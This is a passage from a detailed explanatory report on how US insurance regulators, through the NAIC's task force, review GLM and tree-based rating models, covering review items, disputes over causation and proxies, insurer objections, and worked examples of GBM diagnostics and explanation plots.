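| 95% confidence interval | 0.140 to 0.532 | −0.262 to 0.052 |
| Same interval as relativities | 1.15 to 1.70 | 0.77 to 1.05 |
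| p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.19 |

The confidence interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the characteristic had no effect. Here the data clearly support a surcharge for a recent claim, although they are consistent with anything from 15 to 70 percent. The mileage discount is doubtful because its interval includes 1.00, which would mean no discount.

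Under the NAIC guidance, reviewers should question p-values above 5 percent but accept that reasonable business judgment can sometimes justify them. If mileage's p-value were that high, for example, a reviewer would ask why the insurer kept mileage in the model, and the insurer might answer that people who drive less have fewer chances to crash.

A low p-value can also be weak evidence. CASTF gave the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, which is far weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. If the 1,000 variables were all useless and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would reach 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. The ranking of items makes this harder to check, because reviewers see p-values at Level 1 but the list of rejected variables only at Level 4. They can still ask how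 many variables the insurer tried, which fits under a Level 1 item on how it selected them.

The reviewer then compares the current relativity for each characteristic with the one the model indicates and the one the insurer has selected. If the current relativity for a recent claim is 1.20 and the model indicates 1.40, a selected relativity of 1.30 moves toward the indicated value, but the insurer would need to explain a selection of 1.10, which moves away from it.

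The next check compares the model's predictions with actual claims on an actual-against-expected plot. The horizontal axis shows the categories of a characteristic, such as bands of annual mileage. Two points above each band show the average predicted cost and the average actual cost. If the model predicted $400 for low-mileage drivers in the holdout data and they cost $440, the discount may be too generous. Insurers often build models on data from many states, and in a small state actual costs can fluctuate widely by chance. Some regulators still require a test on their own state's data, especially when that data contradicts the countrywide results.

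A reviewer with serious concerns can also request the figures Nevada relied on, which consider one characteristic at a time. CASTF advised against letting these figures override the GLM, but they can reveal a problem. If a characteristic has a relativity of 1.5 on its own and 1.25 in the GLM, other characteristics probably account for the difference. If it has a relativity of 0.7 on its own and 1.25 in the GLM, the insurer would be surcharging a group that has cost less than average, and the reviewer should find out why.

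Many of these checks depend on coefficients, which random forests and GBMs do not have. CASTF acknowledged that parts of its list might not apply to other kinds of model, and the NAIC added a version for tree-based models in 2022.

### The dispute over causation

Comment letters on the May 2019 draft complained mainly about the number and confidentiality of the items and about causation, according to Richard Piazza, the Louisiana actuary who had questioned Allstate's plan and who reported to CASTF on the drafting.

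The white paper asked insurers to explain why a characteristic should raise or lower claims, in addition to showing that it did so in the data. An insurer that used murder or theft figures to predict wind damage, for example, would have to give a reason. The October 2019 draft put this strongly, saying that regulators throughout the paper were asking modelers to "go beyond correlation and document their basic, causal understanding" of the variables. The drafters were worried about data mining, which turns up many correlations that arise by chance, and they thought that knowing the causes could help reviewers pick out the correlations likely to last.

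In March 2020, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, raised a legal objection in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*. It argued that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts losses and have rejected a requirement to show a causal connection. NAMIC said regulators could not create that requirement in a white paper, because decisions to restrict a predictive factor belong to legislatures. It also thought the white paper was probably an unlawful regulation, since state law requires formal rulemaking before an agency adopts a general standard.

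The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in a letter to the task force, *Predictive Model White Paper, Exposed 10-15-2019* (2019), that the new standards "could make the practice of modeling itself untenable" because causality is so hard to prove.

The regulators had answered much of NAMIC's objection in the October draft. They agreed that no state requires proof of causation, but saw an "immense difference of both degree and kind" between proving a cause and discussing a plausible connection. Insurers could still be asked to discuss the connection. The draft also called proof of causation "neither practical nor expected", so NAMIC overstated what insurers would have to show. But NAMIC had reason to object to the wording, because "causal understanding" suggests more than a plausible connection.

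CASTF later softened the language:

| Subject | October 2019 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative on the rating plan's variables (Level 2) | A "logical and intuitive" relationship to cost | A "rational" relationship to cost |
| Explanation for each variable in the model (Level 3) | Considering possible causation "is relevant" | Considering it "may be relevant" |
| Modelers' causal understanding | Regulators ask for it throughout | Passage removed; causation listed as a topic for possible future guidance |

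R Street's finance director, Lehmann, welcomed the first change, writing in *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* (2020) that a sound variable may turn out to be counterintuitive. The American Academy of Actuaries, the actuarial profession's main public policy body, was concerned about the word "rational". It wrote in its letter *CASTF Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* (2019) that the word was less precise than the test elsewhere in the draft, that a characteristic be related to differences in expected loss or expense. The Academy repeated the point in a later letter, but CASTF kept the word.

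Under the final text, an insurer that cannot offer a rational explanation may face "greater scrutiny", but CASTF did not make the lack of such an explanation a reason to refuse the rate.

The demand for a reason helps screen out pure noise, since nobody could sensibly explain the random columns that passed the significance test in the NAIC staff's experiment. It is less effective against variables that measure something real, because a modeler who already knows the direction of a correlation can usually think of a reason for it.

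### Proxies and disparate impact

NAMIC also accused CASTF of introducing a disparate-impact test, under which a practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more heavily, even if nobody intended that. NAMIC pointed to two passages in the draft. One told reviewers to obtain definitions of all the variables in a model, including any "proxy variable". The other suggested they consider whether any inputs were proxies for prohibited characteristics. These passages were weak evidence of such a test, since neither explained how to measure differences between groups or set a limit on them.

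In the final text, CASTF listed proxies and disparate impact among the subjects outside the paper's scope. It also changed a passage that had described some rating factors, such as education and occupation, as potentially "against public policy". The new wording is "contrary to state laws and/or regulations", which leaves less room for a regulator's own views.

But CASTF also added a question to Level 1. The October draft had told reviewers to ask how an insurer checked that data from outside sources were accurate. The final version told them to ask also how it checked that the data lacked "obvious correlation to protected classes". CASTF did not explain how to measure that correlation, and Colorado and New York later adopted their own testing rules. NAMIC has not changed its position. Its *Big Data Artificial Intelligence Dispelling Five Common Myths* (2025) lists as a myth the idea that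 disparate impact from AI should be prohibited.

### Early demands in Washington and Maine

In the fall of 2019, while CASTF was still drafting the white paper, the R Street Institute complained in *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* that some states were already acting on the paper's recommendations. It said Washington's insurance department had begun to ask insurers that used credit scores for every formula and rating factor in their models. The department had reinterpreted a 17-year-old law on multivariate analysis, without any new law or regulation. R Street called the result "desk drawer rules", requirements that regulators apply without publishing them. Maine, whose staff had helped to draft the white paper, was also said to be demanding details of credit models that insurers had not previously disclosed. These accounts were second-hand, and R Street quoted neither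 department.

R Street presented the demands as a break with more than two decades of practice. That may have been true in Washington and Maine, but Nevada had long demanded complete credit models, and the NCOIL act required insurers to file them. The complaint about unpublished rules is stronger, because an insurer cannot prepare for a requirement it has never seen. A public list of 79 items helps with that, although insurers still have to find out which items a given state requires. In her part of the 2021 presentation by Hintikka and colleagues, Sandra Darby, Maine's actuary, included a slide headed "Additional information required for review of GLMs". Its items included the percentage of the data held out for testing.

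The R Street Institute also worried that vendors might withdraw their models if they could not count on their trade secrets being protected. It urged regulators to concentrate on the rates a model produced instead of its inner workings. It credited models such as credit scores with greatly improving the market. In the 1980s, up to half of drivers in some states could get car insurance only through high-risk pools of last resort. By 2018, these pools held more than 1 percent of policies in only four states. The letter does not separate the effect of the models from other changes over that period.

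The regulators replied that they had reviewed models in depth for many years under existing confidentiality laws. They called this "prima facie evidence" that the harm predicted by R Street would not happen. Lehmann was not reassured, and noted that the regulators had also said it "would be unfortunate" if a vendor withdrew a model.

CASTF made some concessions. It replaced an earlier promise to keep models confidential "where appropriate" with a promise to do so in accordance with state law, and the final text says a state's protections continue to apply if the NAIC or another outside party joins the review. CASTF also moved access to the modelers from Level 3 to Level 4. It kept the Level 2 request for every coefficient needed to calculate the model's prediction for any real or hypothetical customer, although the drafters said most regulators had no plans to rebuild models.

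Some thought the regulators were asking for too much, but Hennosy, in *Actuaries at Play*, an opinion column in the insurance magazine *Rough Notes*, mocked the best practices as an aid for reviewers who want to look as if they understand what they are "about to rubber stamp". CASTF had no ready way to answer this criticism with evidence. When a member suggested in October 2019 that the task force revisit the paper a year or so after adoption, Darby asked what objective measure would show how well it was working. Vigliaturo was reluctant to reopen a document that had already taken so long.

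### What the profession requires of actuaries

Insurers often defend a filing by citing the actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs), which the profession's Actuarial Standards Board writes. ASOP 12 covers risk classification, which sorts customers into groups that pay different prices. Under the wording CASTF quoted in 2019, actuaries had to select characteristics "related to expected outcomes" but did not have to establish cause and effect. According to NAMIC, actuarial authorities treat correlation with expected experience as enough to justify a characteristic.

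CASTF complained that insurers often quote what the ASOP 12 sentence says about cause and effect and leave out what it says about expected outcomes. The criticism is fair, but the full sentence does not require a rational explanation either, so R Street was right that the regulators were asking for more than ASOP 12 does.

The October 2019 text in the NAIC packet notes that data scientists and other modelers who are not actuaries do not have to follow actuarial standards. It adds that the standards do not override state law, and that for actuaries who work as regulators they are a minimum that they may exceed.

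ASOP 56, which took effect in October 2020, covers modeling more generally. An actuary who relies on a model built by someone else, such as a vendor, should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, how it basically works, and its main sensitivities and limitations. If the actuary can learn little about how the model works, they should disclose how much they relied on it. An actuary may therefore be able to comply while using a credit score whose formula the vendor keeps secret. Under the white paper, the department's reviewer would still want to know which variables went into the score.

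In 2019 the Actuarial Standards Board asked whether it should write a separate standard for property and casualty rate filings. CASTF's members disagreed about the idea when they discussed it in November. Kevin Dyke of Michigan said that the existing standards promoted good practice without displacing the law. Gennady Stolyarov, the actuary responsible for Nevada's credit reviews, opposed a new standard because he expected industry and consulting actuaries to write most of it and insurers to cite it when resisting regulators' objections. Gordon Hay of Nebraska had not yet seen a reason for one, and noted that ASOPs do not bind the people who usually submit the filings.

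## The 2022 appendix for random forests and gradient boosting

Insurers began filing tree-based models before regulators had agreed on what to ask about them. In December 2021, Kloese, the NAIC staff actuary, told regulators that his team had already reviewed such models for states, without guidance from CASTF. He said that the net effect of the hundreds of trees in a random forest is hard to work out, that random forests tend to overfit, and that auditing their predictions takes much more work than auditing a GLM's. Many of the statistical tests that reviewers ran on GLMs did not apply to random forests. All of this is also true of GBMs.

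### From the first draft to the final list

CASTF released draft guidance for comment that month. The draft, the NAIC's *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021), reworded the white paper's list to fit random forests but did not cover GBMs. In *CASTF Exposure* (2022), an email sent on the last day for comments, the consultant David Heppen proposed that insurers describe every hyperparameter, give its value, explain what a higher or lower value would do, and discuss any tests of how much the choice mattered. CASTF put his wording into the final version almost unchanged. According to Kloese and colleagues, CASTF adopted the appendix in the summer of 2022, by which time the text also covered GBMs.

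The final NAIC list has 80 items, one more than the GLM list, and uses the same four levels of importance. Most items carry over with little change, including the questions about data sources, sub-models and the effect of new rates on existing customers. The important differences are in how early a reviewer should ask for an explanation of the model.

| Information | GLM list | Tree list |
|---|---|---|
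| A rational explanation for each variable in the model | Level 3 | Level 1, with a plot of the variable's effect |
| What a reviewer needs to calculate any prediction | Level 2: every coefficient | Level 1: every tree, or an equivalent |
| 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| A first screen for weak variables | Level 1: p-values | Level 1: variable importance |

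With a GLM, a reviewer can read the relativities first and ask for explanations only where something looks odd. A GBM has no relativities to read, so the insurer has to explain every variable before the review can start. These explanations are held to the same standard as those for a GLM.

### Trees, depth and learning rate

Anyone who builds a GBM has to choose its hyperparameters, and different choices can produce different prices from the same data. The NAIC asks for all of these settings at Level 1, with the insurer's reasons for each.

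| Setting | What it controls | NAIC's guide for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | How long the model goes on averaging or correcting | Enough to reduce the error to an acceptable level, but no more than needed |
| Maximum depth | The number of splits between the top of a tree and its final groups | Eight or more is extremely high |
| Learning rate (GBMs only) | The share of each tree's correction that the model keeps | 0.20 or less is common |
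| Minimum data per node | The smallest group a tree may create | No figure |
| Share of records sampled | How much of the data each tree uses | No figure; 50 percent is an example |
| Variables considered at each split | How much the trees differ from one another | Often the square root of the number available, such as 10 out of 100 |

A tree's depth matters because the number of groups can double with each extra level. Suppose an insurer has data on 100,000 cars with 5,000 claims. A tree of depth three has at most 8 final groups, which would average 625 claims each. A tree of depth eight can have 256 groups, with about 20 claims each. The chance variation in a count of claims is roughly its square root, so the typical error is 4 percent at depth three and 23 percent at depth eight. Groups with fewer claims than average will have larger errors.

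Setting a minimum amount of data per node limits this problem directly. If there was no minimum, or a very small one, the NAIC tells reviewers to ask what the insurer did after modeling to adjust for groups with too little data.

The learning rate and the number of trees make sense only together. Take a group of customers whose cost the model initially gets wrong, and suppose every tree identifies the remaining error exactly. With a learning rate of η, the share of the error left after B trees is

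(1 − η)^B

At a learning rate of 0.20, ten trees leave about 11 percent of the error. At 0.01, it takes 222 trees to reduce the error that much. A model with a thousand trees therefore does not necessarily fit the data more closely than one with fifty. The guide figure of 0.20 is fairly loose, since it is at least 20 times the rates that the Verisk data scientists had called typical.

These figures are rules of thumb, and NAIC staff put them slightly differently. Kloese says in the slides that a depth of more than eight may be too high, while the appendix sets the threshold at eight. No rate law limits the depth of a tree, so a reviewer can't refuse a model for having nine levels but can use the figures to decide when to ask for a better explanation.

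The sensitivity testing that Heppen suggested is probably more useful than any of the guide figures. An insurer might refit the model with a depth of four instead of eight and compare the results on new data. If the simpler model predicts nearly as well, the insurer has little reason to file the more complex one. The NAIC applies the same reasoning to the number of trees, preferring the smaller model if the reduction in error is similar. But it asks insurers only to discuss the sensitivity tests they completed, and an insurer may not have run any.

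### Deviance and lift charts

The appendix describes tree-based models as "notorious for overfitting", and it gives reviewers two main ways to detect it. One is a plot of the model's deviance against the number of trees. Deviance measures how far the predictions are from the actual results, and lower is better. It compares the model with a "saturated" one that matches every record exactly:

deviance = 2 × (log-likelihood of the saturated model − log-likelihood of the model)

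For a model that predicts the number of claims using the Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, this becomes

deviance = 2 × Σ [y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)]

where y is a customer's actual number of claims, μ is the predicted number, and the first term is zero if the customer had no claims. If the model predicts 0.1 claims, a customer with no claims adds 0.2 to the total, and a customer with one claim adds about 2.8.

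The NAIC asks for a plot showing that deviance falls with each additional tree. It doesn't specify which data the insurer should use, and this matters a great deal. Here are some invented figures for the average deviance per car:

| Number of trees | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.310 | 0.315 |
| 500 | 0.295 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.286 | 0.301 |
| 2,000 | 0.272 | 0.303 |
| 4,000 | 0.251 | 0.312 |

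On the training data, the model seems to keep improving up to 4,000 trees. On the test data, it stops improving at around 1,000 and then gets worse, because the later trees are fitting chance patterns. According to the appendix's glossary, deviance on training data always falls as a model becomes more complex. An insurer could therefore satisfy the request with a plot based on training data, which would provide no evidence about overfitting.

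The item on the number of trees is more careful. It suggests checking where the error on test data levels off, or using the "out-of-bag" error, which the software calculates by predicting each record with only the trees that were not trained on it. This works because each tree is trained on a random sample of the records. If the sample is as large as the dataset and the same record can be drawn more than once, each tree misses about 37 percent of the records.

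Some software automatically stops adding trees when the error no longer improves, and the NAIC asks insurers to explain the stopping rule. A reviewer should also ask which records the rule used, because test data used to decide when to stop can't also be used for the final test.

The other main check is a pair of lift charts, one on training data and one on test data. Suppose the model predicts an average cost of $900 for the most expensive tenth of customers. If the actual average is $890 in the training data but $700 in the test data, the model has exaggerated how risky these customers are, and the training chart alone would not show it.

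Neither check covers individual variables. For these, the NAIC asks for a comparison of average predictions with average results for each variable, or at least for those that matter most or look suspicious, including possible proxies for a protected class. But this comparison also measures fit to the training data, which a boosted model will usually fit well whether or not the pattern is real. In 2024, Kloese and colleagues gave the better advice of plotting the same comparison with holdout data.

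### Variable importance in place of p-values

A reviewer facing a GLM with 40 variables can start with the ones that have high p-values. For tree-based models, the NAIC offers variable importance plots as a substitute. These rank the variables by how much they contribute to the model, but there are several ways to measure that. Kloese listed three:

- *gain*, the improvement in accuracy from splits on the variable
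- *cover*, the number of records those splits affect
- *frequency*, the number of times the trees split on the variable

They can disagree. Suppose a model has three variables, and two of the measures come out like this:

| Variable | Share of gain | Share of splits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior claims | 60% | 10% |
| Value of the car | 25% | 60% |
| Annual mileage | 15% | 30% |

Few drivers have more than two or three prior claims, so the trees can split that variable in only a few places, but each split greatly improves the predictions. The value of a car can be split at thousands of points, and the trees split on it often for small gains. Counting splits therefore ranks car value above prior claims, while measuring how much the splits improve the predictions reverses the order. This is why the NAIC also asks how the insurer calculated importance.

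Reviewers should look at both ends of the variable importance ranking. The most important variables have the largest effect on what customers pay. The least important may not belong in the model, and Kloese compared them to variables with high p-values in a GLM. The comparison helps reviewers decide where to look first, but it is limited because an importance score, unlike a p-value, has no benchmark for what chance alone would produce. A column of random numbers will get some importance if any tree splits on it, and no agreed threshold separates that from a weak but real effect.

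Correlation between variables makes low importance harder to interpret. If the driver's age and years since licensing carry much the same information, the trees will use sometimes one and sometimes the other, so each gets only part of the credit. The NAIC warns of this and adds that a variable with low importance may still be useful if it combines with others to identify an unusual group of customers. A variable that doubles the price for one driver in a thousand may rank near the bottom, even though the law protects that driver as much as anyone else.

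Importance plots also don't show the direction of a variable's effect. A plot can show that age matters more than mileage, but a reviewer needs a different kind of plot to see whether older drivers pay more or less.

### Three ways to plot a variable's effect

The NAIC asks for at least one plot for every variable in the model, with comments on why the relationship is reasonable for any variable that causes concern. The insurer can use partial dependence, accumulated local effects or Shapley plots. All three are meant to provide something like a relativity for a model that doesn't have any, but they measure different things and can give different results.

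*Partial dependence* is the simplest. To find the effect of being 20 years old, the software changes every customer's age to 20, leaves everything else as it was, runs the model, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for every other age. If f is the model's prediction and n is the number of customers, the partial dependence at age v is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other characteristics of customer i)

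with the sum running over all the customers. The trouble is that changing one characteristic and leaving the rest alone can create people who could not exist. Suppose a model has learned a simple rule. Anyone licensed for ten years or more costs $500. Among the others, drivers under 22 cost $1,200 and older ones cost $900. The insurer has four customers:

| Customer | Age | Years licensed | Prediction |
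|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | $900 |
| 3 | 58 | 40 | $500 |
| 4 | 62 | 42 | $500 |

To compare ages 20 and 24, partial dependence gives all four customers each of those ages in turn:

| Customer | Years licensed | Prediction at age 20 | Prediction at age 24 | Possible at these ages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1,200 | $900 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | $1,200 | $900 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | $500 | $500 | No |
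| 4 | 42 | $500 | $500 | No |
| Average | | $850 | $700 | |

Half of each average comes from impossible drivers, who have held a license for longer than they have been alive. The training data contains no such drivers, but the model still produces predictions for them. A reviewer would conclude from the plot that a 20-year-old pays about 21 percent more than a 24-year-old ($850 compared with $700). Among drivers who could be 20 or 24, the difference is 33 percent ($1,200 compared with $900).

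*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes. The software divides the variable's range into narrow intervals. Within each one, it takes only the customers who are already there, moves them from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in their predictions. It then adds up these changes from left to right:

ALE(v) = Σ (average change in interval k) − constant

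where the sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the average change in interval k is

(1/n_k) × Σ [f(upper edge, other characteristics) − f(lower edge, other characteristics)]

for the n_k customers in that interval. The constant sets the average effect to zero. In the example, only customers 1 and 2 are between 20 and 24. Moving either of them from 20 to 24 lowers the prediction from $1,200 to $900, so the ALE plot falls by $300. Partial dependence showed a fall of only $150.

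Kloese told regulators that accumulated local effects (ALE) plots were a better option than partial dependence plots when variables are correlated, as they usually are in insurance. But wide ALE intervals reintroduce combinations of traits that no real driver could have, and narrow ones may contain too few customers. The appendix notes that partial dependence assumes a variable is independent of the others, but lets the insurer choose the plot. It places the table of correlations, which a reviewer could use to see when partial dependence is risky, at Level 3. In a 2025 draft checklist for its own staff, the NAIC moved the correlations into the information it needs before starting a full review.

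*Shapley plots* start from one customer instead of one value. They divide the gap between that customer's prediction and the average prediction among the customer's characteristics. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the members of a team. For a model with p characteristics, the share of characteristic j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

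Here S is any set of characteristics without j, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every such set. One common definition of v(S) is the average prediction when the characteristics in S come from this customer and the rest come from each customer in the data in turn. The formula adds the characteristics one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when j is added.

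For customer 1 there are only two orders, age first or years licensed first. The four averages are:

| Taken from customer 1 | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $775 |
| Age only | $850 |
| Years licensed only | $975 |
| Both | $1,200 |

Age adds $75 if it comes first ($850 − $775) and $225 if it comes second ($1,200 − $975), so its share is the average of the two, $150. Years licensed adds $200 if it comes first and $350 if it comes second, so its share is $275. The two shares add up to $425, the difference between the average prediction and this customer's.

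An insurer could use these figures to answer a complaint, which neither of the other plots allows. But the $150 applies to this customer and is not a relativity, since another 20-year-old could have a different figure. The calculation used the $850 average, so it also includes the drivers licensed before birth.

For prediction, trees generally handle correlated variables better than GLMs do, because each split uses only one variable and the software does not have to estimate two overlapping effects at once. Correlated variables still make the model harder to explain, because the importance scores are divided among them and the plots are distorted.

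### Interactions that the plots average away

Insurers use deep trees because they find interactions between characteristics. A single curve for each variable is badly suited to showing them. Take Kloese's small tree for prior claims and age, and suppose one driver in ten has a prior claim. The partial dependence is then

under 20: 0.1 × $20 + 0.9 × $14 = $14.60

20 or older: 0.1 × $16 + 0.9 × $6 = $7.00

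The ratio is 2.09, so the plot suggests that youth roughly doubles the price. It doesn't show that the increase is only 25 percent for drivers with a claim. The curve could even be flat if a characteristic raised the price for half the customers and lowered it by the same amount for the others.

An online course, *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications*, explains when a plot is complete and when it is only an approximation. If every tree in a boosted model has a single split, no tree can combine two characteristics. The trees that split on age add up to one function of age, the trees that split on mileage add up to another, and one plot for each shows everything the model does. With a log link, the insurer could even turn such a model into a table of relativities. If one tree adds 0.08 for drivers under 25 and another adds 0.03 for drivers under 30, then:

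| Age | Sum of the trees | Relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 25 to 29 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 30 or older | 0 | 1.00 |

A reviewer could check this table like any other. Once the trees have two levels, the model can contain interactions between pairs of characteristics, and each further level allows larger combinations, so a tree with six levels can combine six characteristics. With 12 characteristics, there are 12 plots of one characteristic each to read, but 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three.

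The appendix tells reviewers to get the reason for any interaction and its effect. That instruction suits GLMs better, because a modeler adds each interaction deliberately and can say why. In a GBM, the software may create hundreds of interactions without anyone choosing them. The appendix doesn't tell reviewers to get plots of two variables together, but a reviewer could still ask for plots of the few pairs that matter most. Shapley plots can help find these pairs, since they usually have one dot per customer. If customers of the same age have widely scattered dots, some other characteristic is changing the effect of age, although the plot may not show which one.

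An average curve can look reasonable while the model overcharges a particular group of customers. This matters legally because rate law concerns how prices compare between customers. An insurer can also produce plots that misrepresent its model, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the plots as proof of how the model sets prices.

Insurers can make the plots more informative by restricting the model before they fit it. The course's example, a model fitted to about 542,000 training records from French motor insurance, lets the vehicle's characteristics interact with each other but keeps the driver's age, the region and the population density separate. This restricted model predicted nearly as well as an unrestricted one. One plot is again enough to fully describe the effect of each of the three separate characteristics, so the reviewer can concentrate on the vehicle.

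Another restriction, a monotonic constraint, allows the prediction to move in only one direction as a variable increases. An insurer might require that, all else equal, the predicted cost of a collision claim never falls as the car's value rises. An ordinary plot can show the right direction on average even when the predictions for some customers move the other way, but the constraint applies to every customer. In the French example, adding two such constraints made the predictions only slightly worse. That result may not hold for another insurer's data, but an insurer can run the same comparison on its own. The appendix includes a question about why the insurer chose its design over the alternatives, which a reviewer can use to request this comparison.

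### The audit requirement

Plots only summarize the model, so the NAIC also asks for enough documentation to reproduce the model's predictions. At Level 2, the insurer should provide 5 to 10 sample records with each customer's characteristics and final prediction, and explain how to calculate the prediction from the characteristics using the rest of the filing. In Kloese's illustration, a 16-year-old with no prior claims drives a five-year-old car. Three of the trees predict $50, $40 and $30, and the forest's prediction is $40. For a GBM, the reviewer would add up the outputs of the trees, apply the learning rate and reverse the link function.

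The more demanding item is at Level 1. The insurer should document the model completely enough that someone could calculate the rate for any theoretical customer. It can do this in one of three ways:

- a diagram of every tree
- a set of if-else statements that reproduces the trees
- a table of every possible combination of characteristics, with the prediction for each

Suppose a GBM has 1,000 trees of depth six and uses 12 characteristics, each with ten possible values. Each tree can have up to 2^6 = 64 final groups, or leaves, so the model can have up to 64,000. If the insurer wrote one if-else rule for each leaf and printed 60 rules to a page, the document would run to almost 1,100 pages. A full table, with a row for every combination of values, would be impractical. It would need 10^12 (one trillion) rows, and a computer writing a million rows per second would take more than eleven days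 to produce it.

A GLM with the same 12 characteristics has 109 coefficients. It has nine for each characteristic, because one of the ten values serves as the base, plus one for the starting value (12 × 9 + 1). There are still a trillion possible customers, but a reviewer can calculate the price for any of them by looking up 12 relativities and multiplying them by the starting value.

| | GLM | GBM |
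|---|---|---|
| What defines the model | 109 coefficients | Up to 64,000 leaves |
| Steps to price one customer | Multiply 12 relativities by the base price | Follow 1,000 trees and add the results |
| Rows in a table of every combination | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

The rules also have to cover missing answers and categories absent from the training data, such as a newly launched car. The NAIC notes that tree-based models handle these cases differently and asks the insurer to specify its method.

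### The insurers' objection

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group whose members sell about two-thirds of US property and casualty insurance, challenged this kind of documentation in a July 2025 letter about the draft checklist for NAIC staff. The letter appears in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), a packet of meeting papers. APCIA accepted that insurers could show every tree and every if-then statement. But it couldn't see how the NAIC planned to use such lengthy documentation, "which may have no added value and insight", and asked for an explanation before the review period closed. It also pointed out that a table of every combination was no more feasible for trees than for GLMs, and asked how regulators had used such tables in the past.

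APCIA objected more strongly to another item, a spreadsheet listing the current, indicated and proposed factor for each level of each variable. Reviewers rely on this comparison for GLMs. In a GBM, no tree in the new model corresponds to any tree in the old one. Modelers also don't normally adjust the factors by hand, so the indicated and proposed columns would match. The revised checklist added a request that suits trees better. If an insurer uses its model to sort customers into tiers and then sets a factor for each tier, it should disclose where the chosen factors differ from the indicated ones.

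The NAIC's staff had already moved some way toward APCIA's position on full documentation. Their draft checklist lists a diagram of the first tree and ten worked examples as essential, and documentation of the whole model as only sometimes needed. The 2022 appendix lists full documentation as necessary to begin a review. CASTF adopted the staff manual in November 2025, but the checklist covers what the NAIC's own reviewers need, and a state can still follow the appendix. The first tree is a sensible one to diagram for a GBM because it is the only one that makes much sense by itself, but it shows little about the finished model.

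APCIA is right that a reviewer would learn very little from reading a thousand trees. The plots, despite their faults, are better for understanding a model. For judging fairness, customer records like the ones Allstate supplied in Maryland may be more useful than the plots. The better argument for full documentation is that it lets someone other than the insurer reproduce a price. If the filing contains only plots and a few examples, the department cannot check whether a customer who complains was charged the approved price, or whether the insurer has changed the model since approval.

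Ten worked examples are a weak substitute. If an error in the insurer's system affects one customer in a hundred, the chance that it affects none of ten randomly chosen customers is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. The examples are weaker still because the insurer normally picks them.

Even with full documentation, a department may be unable to recalculate every premium. The NAIC acknowledges that reviewers may not be able to get all the inputs, particularly for credit scores and for telematics models, which use data on how a person drives. Many departments also have few people who could program a full audit. The appendix doesn't specify a format for the documentation, so an insurer can provide either a thousand printed diagrams or a file of rules that a computer can run. A department would have a realistic chance of checking thousands of premiums only with the file.

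## Smoothed and penalized regressions as alternatives to tree models

An insurer can avoid most of this documentation by filing a simpler model, but it may lose predictive accuracy. In published comparisons, the advantage of GBMs ranges from substantial to none.

### How much accuracy a GBM adds

A GBM should do best where the effect of one characteristic depends on others. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, give the example of an 18-year-old with a high-powered car in a dense city, who may be riskier than separate factors for age, power and location would suggest. A GBM can find such a combination without the modeler specifying it, but only with enough data.

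Chevalier and Côté (2025), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, compared boosted models with a plain GLM and a smoothed regression on five public insurance datasets. The smoothed regression replaces the GLM's straight lines with curves, and neither regression includes interactions. The table shows how much of the deviance each model removed compared with predicting the same claim frequency for everyone, so higher values are better.

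| Dataset | Policies | GLM | Smoothed regression | GBM | Explainable boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| freMTPL | 678,013 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| freMPL | 165,200 | 59.5% | 66.5% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| BelgianMTPL | 163,212 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| swauto | 62,436 | 24.5% | 26.2% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| pg15training | 50,000 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 24.1% | 25.0% |

The GBM had lower error than the GLM on all five datasets, with reductions ranging from 0.9 to 13.9 percent. On freMTPL, the GLM left about 80 percent of the deviance unexplained and the GBM about 76 percent, a 4.6 percent reduction in error. The largest reduction was on freMPL, but it doesn't seem to require trees, since the smoothed regression did better than the GBM there. The smoothed regression also did slightly better than the GBM on swauto.

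Results for claim size were weaker. With the gamma distribution, a common choice for claim amounts, the GBM did worse than the GLM on three of five datasets. XGBoost, a faster version of gradient boosting, did at least as well as the GLM on four. These datasets were smaller, with 9,000 to 49,000 records.

Boosted models also don't automatically predict the right total number of claims. LightGBM, another boosting package, predicted between 12 and 54 percent fewer claims than policyholders made, while the GLM was within 2 percent of the actual total. An insurer would have to rescale such predictions, or its rates would be inadequate.

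These figures probably overstate what a GBM adds for an insurer whose actuaries have already put the important interactions into their GLM. They could also understate the benefit, because the frequency datasets have only 6 to 13 characteristics and insurers often have many more. Each comparison used a single random test sample of 15 percent of the data, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

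*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) uses a harder baseline, a GLM whose categories were taken from a boosted model. It compares ten models of claim size fitted to car insurance data from 2012 to 2021. On test data, XGBoost's deviance was 0.4 percent lower than the GLM's, and the best model's was 0.6 percent lower. XGBoost was more accurate than the GLM according to one statistical test and less accurate according to another, so it isn't clear that its gain was real.

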